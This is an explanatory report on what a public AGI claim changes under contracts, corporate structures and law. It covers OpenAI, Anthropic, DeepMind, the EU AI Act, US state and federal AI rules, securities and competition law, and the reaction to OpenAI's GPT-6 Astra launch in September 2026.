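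Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the verdict set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge thought an appeal would be difficult. The jury had to decide when Musk should have known enough to sue, which is a question of fact, and she found "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if Musk won the appeal, the case would probably return to the trial court, where he would still have to prove that the trust existed.

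The rulings on who had standing to sue matter more than the verdict for anyone who hopes to enforce OpenAI's mission after AGI. Musk co-founded the charity, paid for much of its early work and could afford years of litigation, yet he could not sue on its behalf. An ordinary member of the public would have even less chance. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that the Foundation operates under the oversight of "not 1 but 2" attorneys general. In practice, they are nearly the only outsiders who can hold it to its mission.

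### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders, according to Fortune's description of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost every other matter, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the co-founders hold that share through a jointly owned company.

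Suppose another company offered to buy Anthropic soon after Anthropic built AGI. The board would normally have to approve the sale first, and the trust would have chosen most of the board's members. If the shareholders then voted, and the founders' share counted as usual, all the other shareholders together would have 49.9% of the vote and could not outvote the founders. Amazon's stake, though worth tens of billions of dollars, could not change the result unless the founders were divided.

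The trustees have less of a financial conflict of interest than OpenAI's Foundation, which gains or loses billions of dollars as OpenAI's share price moves. But the Foundation's shares give it money to spend on the public, whereas a trust that only elects directors has no profits to distribute. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing the 50.1% vote. Their pledge does not affect what Amazon, Google or any other shareholder earns.

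The founders' and the trust's control can both end. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it, so its strength depends on who must agree to an amendment. None of these terms depends on AGI, so declaring it would not change the trustees' or founders' votes.

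### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, it promised the founders an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 that a separate agreement, signed before the sale, would give that board, rather than Google, control of any AGI DeepMind built. The companies never disclosed the board's members.

The agreement was stronger on paper than OpenAI's charter because it named a body to take charge. But Google owned DeepMind, paid for its researchers and computing, and could replace its directors. If Google had ignored the agreement, DeepMind would have had to take its parent company to court. DeepMind had no independent shareholder with a financial reason to sue, and it was not a charity that an attorney general had to protect.

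DeepMind's founders seem to have recognised the problem, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting that independence. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Even if the old agreement still applied, the merger would have made it harder to tell whether an AGI was DeepMind's.

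Musk testified that he helped found OpenAI because Google had the money, computers and talent for AI, and there was "no counterbalance". OpenAI's nonprofit has kept more formal independence than DeepMind did, largely because the nonprofit kept the right to appoint directors when OpenAI took outside investment.

### A pledge triggered by profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Because the trigger is profit, the commitment would apply whether or not a company called its system AGI, and nobody would have to define the term.

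The payment works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The example below uses the paper's illustrative rates and assumes a world product of $120 trillion and a company that earns $3 trillion in a year.

| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in this band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
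| 1% to 10% | $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

On a profit of $3 trillion, the company would pay $370.8 billion, or about 12%. If it earned $100 billion, it would pay nothing, even if everyone agreed that it had built AGI. A 26% shareholder's portion of $3 trillion would be $780 billion. At these rates, the clause would give away more than 26% of profits only if they exceeded about $16 trillion a year. In all but the most extreme cases, OpenAI's Foundation is therefore entitled to more than this version of the clause would provide, unless new share issues shrink its stake much further.

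The proposal appeals mainly because companies can sign while the cost seems small. An investor who sees a 1% chance that a company will earn $3 trillion in a given year would value that year's obligation at about $3.7 billion. But the investor could avoid this cost by backing a competitor that had not signed, so the first company to sign might find it harder to raise money. Directors might also worry that shareholders would sue them for giving away profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows the pledge, since companies may give to charity when it plausibly benefits them, for example by improving their reputation.

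Profit is easier to measure than AGI, but a company has some control over how much it reports. A developer that spent all its revenue on data centres could become very powerful while reporting little profit. Accounting rules can also let an investor report profit from models that another company built. Amazon would pass the first threshold after a few more quarters of gains like those on its investments in Anthropic, which built the models, in the second quarter of 2026, although it had not sold the shares.

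A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under a windfall pledge would also have a strong reason to renegotiate. OpenAI's profit cap was a similar promise, and it lasted six years. Microsoft did better in the reorganisation that ended the cap because OpenAI needed its consent, so Microsoft could bargain for something in return. A windfall pledge would be harder to undo if the recipient had a similar veto, its own money at stake and directors who did not also sit on the developer's board.

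## What a declaration changes in law and regulation

O'Keefe and colleagues tied their windfall pledge to profit so that nobody would have to define AGI. Legislators in the EU, California and New York also avoided the term, and decided which models to cover mainly by how much computing is used to train them. A developer knows that figure by the end of training, so its model usually falls under these laws before anyone can argue about whether it is AGI.

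The table covers the main rules for frontier models as of early December 2026. The last column gives the effect of a developer's public statement that it has built AGI.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Status | Effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No new duty, but possible evidence |
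| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 | No new duty, but a penalty if it misleads about catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No new duty |
| US pre-release review | A classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary | Nothing |

### The European Union

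The AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, a category that is much easier to qualify for than AGI. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, and leading chatbots have had both for years.

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. It must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Any frontier model of 2026 is very likely above the threshold already, so calling it AGI would add no duties under the Act.

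A public declaration could matter more for a model below the training-compute threshold. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category, using criteria such as its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and its number of business users. If a developer used a much more efficient training method to build a highly capable system with 10²⁴ operations and announced that it was AGI, the developer would struggle to persuade the Commission that the model was too weak to qualify.

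The declaration might also prompt the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the developer's model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office can do this when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The declaration might persuade the panel to send one. During an evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can request access to the model, including its source code, and bring in independent experts.

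Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes Commission powers that escalate from requesting information, through evaluating models, to requiring a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of its reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would be about $390 million. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

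Those evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. If a company announced that it had AGI but kept the system for its own research, the Commission probably couldn't use those powers until the company put the system on the market.

### California and New York

SB 53 is better suited to a system that its developer never releases. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter version a year earlier. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency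 Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The risk assessments concern the developer's internal use of its models, so they would cover an unreleased AGI whatever the company called it.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that announced AGI and said nobody could misuse it would risk a penalty if its own tests had shown that the model could help people make biological weapons. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

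New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it. Amendments on 27 March 2026 brought the law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's two thresholds as 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

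Neither state has a higher tier for AGI. Once a large developer has crossed both thresholds, its statutory duties stay much the same even if its next model is ten times as capable. New York's Department of Financial Services can add detail by writing rules under the Act, but changing who is covered would probably require legislation.

### Review before release in the United States

Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a system is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified benchmark of its cyber capabilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order would therefore exclude a system that could do every office job but was poor at hacking, and might cover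 a specialised hacking program.

The order rules out using its review provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, but practice may be stricter than the text. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form with mandatory implications. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the government finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

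On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, following Trump's preference, so the name does not refer to an AGI trigger. The signatories promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats as a continuation of self-regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, a deadline that applies to the models they have now.

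### Laws and bills that do use the words

Congress has used the term "artificial general intelligence" in at least one law in force. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. An earlier version, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

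The section does not define AGI, which matters little because nothing in it depends on whether AGI exists. The committee must prepare policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, study how adversaries might pursue it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. These duties fall on the Pentagon, not developers, and end on 31 December 2027. A company's declaration might move AGI up the agenda of a quarterly meeting, if the committee meets at all. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own.

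In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed much stronger duties in a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer whose system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release the system until it complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is a little under 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so the minimum fine alone might not deter a company that expected to earn billions from a model.

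The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that plausibly circumvent human control.

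The bill's definition of superintelligence is close to many definitions of AGI. It only requires a system to match people at most tasks, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform them. A company that declared AGI under the charter's definition would therefore have largely conceded the first two items. But the consequences would be slight, because no duty in the bill starts when superintelligence arrives. The programme would assess how likely superintelligence was and develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization".

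The bill has not become law. In September 2026 its sponsors were still asking for a vote, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence outright. This bill would change the incentives most, because a company that claimed to have built superintelligence would be supplying evidence against itself. Developers would probably stop using the word, and regulators would have to rely on tests.

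The bills with more support already take that approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have created a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By December, Congress had three serious proposals: the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

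### When a claim of AGI misleads investors

Securities law applies to what both public and private companies tell investors. The main anti-fraud rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company, with fraud, alleging that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did the work by hand.

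A court would have to decide whether "we have built AGI" is a statement of fact. American judges dismiss vague praise as "puffery" because they assume no reasonable investor relies on it. "Our most intelligent model yet" would clearly qualify. An undefined claim of AGI may qualify too, because experts disagree so much about what the term means. But a company that says its system meets the charter's definition and outperformed professionals in 400 of 500 occupations has made a claim that its own test records could disprove.

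Executives usually hedge by giving an opinion, as Brockman did in September 2026 when he said "I think we're there". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in a registration document, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. If OpenAI's evaluators had concluded a week earlier that a model was not AGI, an executive who told investors the opposite without mentioning their findings would risk liability. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

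The statement must also be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts assess an event that may never happen by weighing its probability against the size of its effect. While the AGI clause stood, a formal declaration by OpenAI's board would almost certainly have been material to Microsoft's shareholders. The materiality of a possible declaration was harder to judge. On the invented figures used earlier, a 5% chance of losing $80 billion is an expected loss of $4 billion, or a little over 1% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

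As of April 2026, a declaration would no longer reduce Microsoft's revenue share, so a claim of AGI matters to investors mainly for what it implies about future sales. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would also have to show that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor lost money when the truth came out. That loss could be hard to prove with AGI because the truth may not emerge on any particular day. The share price might instead drift down over a year as customers found the model less useful than promised, and the company would attribute the decline to competition.

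US securities law protects forecasts more than statements about the present. Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, a listed company such as Microsoft can usually predict AGI by 2030 with little legal risk if it adds meaningful warnings. The safe harbour does not cover statements about the present, such as a declaration that AGI already exists, or forecasts made in a company's initial public offering.

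### What a company may say before it lists

A company that plans to sell shares to the public also has to be careful even with true statements. The Securities Act of 1933 prohibits it from offering the shares before it publicly files a registration statement, and the SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in them as a kind of offer. A confidential submission does not count as a public filing, so OpenAI's submission in June 2026 left it under the strictest version of the rule.

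OpenAI could still gauge interest among large institutional investors, announce the basic facts of a planned offering, and give customers its usual product information. It could probably post a new model's features and prices safely. If it posted that the model was AGI and would make OpenAI the most valuable company in history, the post would look much more like an offer of securities, even if every word were true.

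After a public filing, such as Anthropic's in October 2026, a company may make oral offers, but written offers generally have to be in a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements, or come with one. Press interviews can cause trouble. In 2011, just after Groupon filed to list, its chairman told a reporter that the discount company would be "wildly profitable". Groupon had to amend its filing and tell investors not to rely on the remark. If a company breaks these rules, people who bought shares in the offering may have a year to demand their money back, and the SEC can hold up the listing.

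An AGI claim in the registration statement would be riskier still. If the claim were materially false, the company would be liable to investors even if it had honestly believed it. Directors and underwriters could avoid liability by showing that they had investigated properly. Their lawyers would have good reason to remove the term "AGI" or replace it with test results.

### Partnerships and competition law

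Competition authorities are more likely to be interested in a change in who can use a model than in a declaration. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after the fight over Altman's dismissal. British merger law has three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control and a controlling interest. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

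On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to investigate. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's work on mergers, said the decision was not a "clean bill of health" on competition, since the CMA had ruled only on whether it had jurisdiction.

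Declaring AGI under the October 2025 terms would have reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI by ending its exclusivity. The April 2026 amendment did the same without a declaration. The British case could reopen only if Microsoft gained more influence, for instance by acquiring the right to appoint directors or by rescuing OpenAI when no one else would supply it with computing.

A system that could actually do most people's work might bring other deals under review, because it would raise the developer's turnover. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the threshold at the time. Another investment on that scale might now qualify for review simply because Anthropic has grown.

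The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand documents to study three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. In January 2025, its staff reported that the cloud providers had received shares, rights to revenue and, in some cases, consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers, limit rivals' access to computing and engineers, and give cloud providers sensitive information about the developers. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

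The government could still challenge those deals years later, though. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued 30 years later, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the purchase was illegal because it had given du Pont an unfair advantage in winning the carmaker's orders for paint and fabric. The justices considered the likely effect on competition at the time of the lawsuit, rather than at the time of the purchase. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. If OpenAI's models became essential to every software company and Microsoft could get them on better terms than its competitors, the government could challenge a share purchase that had seemed harmless in 2019.

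A developer could also face a lawsuit for cutting off access. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Trinko* (2004). The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company with monopoly power ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local rival and would not sell the rival lift tickets even at full price. If OpenAI built a far superior model and stopped selling it to software companies that competed with its own products, those companies would have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power and had given up profitable sales to harm them. The model's superiority would help them prove monopoly power, but OpenAI could answer that it needed its limited computing capacity for itself.

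### Emergency powers

The US president could intervene faster than any of these agencies, mainly through the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders, and it lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used the information power in an executive order that required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use these powers without finding that AGI exists, so a company's declaration would mainly make their use easier to defend in public.

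It is less clear how far the act would let the government control a model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply. An order for more copies of a model already on sale would be fairly ordinary, but a version without its safeguards would arguably be a new product. The question nearly came up in February 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic during the contract dispute that Basumallik and colleagues mention.

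Under the Defense Production Act, the president can control how a product is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, so the risk of prison for individual executives matters more than the fine. Most of the act's powers are temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, and using those powers after that requires a further extension.

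The Defense Production Act does not allow the government to take over a company. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Nationalising an AI developer would therefore almost certainly require a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. For OpenAI, that could be around $852 billion, its valuation, and the owners would ask for more if they could show that it had AGI.

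Priority orders could still disrupt contracts between developers and cloud providers. The act protects companies from claims for damages when they break a contract to obey such an order. If the Pentagon ordered Microsoft to give Pentagon work priority on Azure, OpenAI might lose computing capacity it had reserved and be unable to sue Microsoft for the loss.

Other emergency laws depend on a foreign connection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, so an American company's AGI would not qualify by itself, but a foreign government's attempt to steal it might. Export controls are more flexible. The Commerce Department could require a licence to send a model's weights abroad, and Microsoft would then need permission from both the government and OpenAI to run the newest models in its European data centres.

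## The announcement of September 2026 and what followed it

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman came close to saying that OpenAI had built AGI, and his remark is the nearest thing yet to a test of what a public claim of AGI does. By then, however, Microsoft and OpenAI had removed their AGI clause, and neither the main AI laws nor the published terms of the largest contracts gave anyone new rights just because a company said it had built AGI.

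### What the three executives said

Brockman hedged, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this model. He personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left readers to decide for themselves. He had been even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

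A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. According to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He did not directly say no, but he made no declaration, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

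The answer also helps to explain why he could speak freely. While the AGI clause stood, Microsoft's lawyers might have read the same remark as the start of a dispute over tens of billions of dollars. By September the remark carried very little risk for OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of what the company's own evaluators believed.

Two days earlier, on a podcast that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. When the host asked how significant a declaration would be, he replied, "I don't think it matters". But he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and Brockman therefore disagreed less than the headlines implied. Both thought current models were near AGI, and neither expected much to follow from declaring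 it. They differed mainly on whether the term was worth using.

On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI models, posted "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had made such an announcement before, as the headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* shows.

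### How outsiders judged the claim

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not think Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it against. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

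Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted that AGI had arrived. The research firm thought Huang's post sounded like marketing, but it also accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had pointed to ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and Forrester thought several of them were tests of superintelligence rather than AGI. Forrester has a point about the bet, which requires a system to complete at least eight of the ten tasks. OpenAI's charter sets a lower standard, since most economically valuable work is routine.

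AGI Society, which organises an academic conference on AGI, published the most systematic assessment, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, on 10 September 2026. The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that researchers have never agreed on a test. It therefore assesses Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

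Astra's results are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, but Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. One test on the society's list, Nils Nilsson's employment test, is close to the charter's definition because it measures AI by the share of human jobs it can do acceptably, and a high mathematics score is weak evidence of that share.

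The AGI Society also points out that Astra was not OpenAI's best system. Within days of the two remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. If any OpenAI system met the charter's definition that month, it may have been an internal one that outsiders could not test.

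### Two scores on the same benchmark

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two headline results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%.

They differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. A game takes many separate requests to the model. With the standard harness, Astra carries only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that Astra can reuse its earlier work.

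| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning is preserved, Astra performs almost equally well at every level of effort. When it isn't, more effort mostly helps, perhaps because the model writes better notes or reconstructs what it has lost. This suggests that the games are well within Astra's ability, and that its difficulty under the standard harness is keeping track of what it has learned. The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

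ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

It still declined to call Astra AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the standard harness, so it considers 62.7% the more relevant figure. Someone deciding whether to buy Astra would care more about 99.9%, because customers can use the memory features too. An expert panel under the October 2025 agreement would have had to choose between the two scores with no guidance from the published terms.

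### Contracts

No published contract changed because of the remark. Even if the old rule on research IP survived the April amendment, it would require a formal declaration, which OpenAI did not make.

OpenAI offered Astra through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock as well as its own API. The April amendment allowed Amazon to offer the model whether or not it was AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's answer to that reporter would have mattered a great deal to Amazon.

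The announcement would have mattered even more in September 2025, when OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself and could have made its president's opinion a formal decision the same afternoon.

### Investment

No investor is known to have released money or changed the terms of an investment because of what Brockman or Huang said. Information Age still gave OpenAI's valuation as more than $852 billion after the launch, but that is weak evidence that investors were indifferent, because a private company's valuation normally changes only when somebody buys its shares at a new price.

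Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but thought it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. A claim of AGI can help raise money without any trigger, by making investors more optimistic. Any effect may not be visible until OpenAI sells shares to the public, and even then it will be hard to separate from the effect of the company's sales figures.

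OpenAI's finance chief was more careful with the term "AGI". *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post for businesses published five days after the launch, introduced Astra as "a major step forward in AI capability". She had good reason to talk about the product, given the rules on publicity before a listing.

### Share prices

Economists use an event study to isolate the effect of an announcement. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, usually from several months of earlier trading. They then use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day of the announcement, and subtract the prediction from what happened:

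abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. The simplest version sets α to zero and β to one, so the prediction is just the market's return. On 3 September the S&P 500 rose 1.1%, Microsoft 2.7% and Nvidia 1.8%, according to Veiga (2026), in *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*. That gives abnormal returns of 1.6% for Microsoft and 0.7% for Nvidia.

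Neither is large enough to mean much. If Microsoft's shares typically move 1.2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, a gap of 1.6% or more, up or down, would occur on nearly one day in five.

The timing also makes it less likely that Brockman's remark was the cause. The table combines Veiga's closing figures with figures from two Chinese market reports. 钛媒体's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，英伟达涨超3%* covers the previous day, and 每日经济新闻's *美股三大股指持续走高 道指、纳指均涨超1%* (2026) covers the morning of the launch. Times are converted to New York time.

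| | 2 September, close | 3 September, 11:18 am | 3 September, close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | −0.84% | +3.18% | +2.7% |
| Nvidia | +3.21% | +1.11% | +1.8% |
| Amazon | +0.02% | +1.19% | – |
| S&P 500 | +0.46% | +0.85% | +1.1% |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) appeared at 2:38 pm. Microsoft's shares had already risen more than three hours earlier, and they lost about half a percentage point of that gain by the close while the market rose slightly. Amazon's gain that morning was close to the market's. Nvidia did better in the afternoon, but it had also just announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $13 billion.

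Reporters published Brockman's remark together with the news of the product, so even perfect price data could not separate investors' reactions to the two. Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their own leading models the same week, which makes any price change harder to interpret.

Investors also had plenty of warning. OpenAI had disclosed Astra's hacking abilities earlier in the week, and Axios (2026) described the model as expected "any day now". An event study measures only the effect of the part of the news that surprises investors. If a completely unexpected launch would raise a share price by 4%, a launch that investors already thought 75% likely would raise it by only 1% on the day.

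If the AGI clause had still existed, economists would have had a much better test. A formal declaration would probably have lowered Microsoft's share price and raised Amazon's, since Amazon would have gained the right to host OpenAI's API. Comparing the two would have removed much of the effect of general enthusiasm for AI. But if Microsoft were worth $4 trillion, even the $80 billion loss in the earlier example would be only 2% of its value, so a single day's trading might not have been conclusive.

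The market's reaction to Huang's post is hard to isolate, even though he launched no product with it. He posted on the Sunday before Labor Day, and American markets did not reopen until Tuesday. By then investors had two more days of other news to react to, and they had heard the claim from him before.

### What bond yields showed around earlier releases

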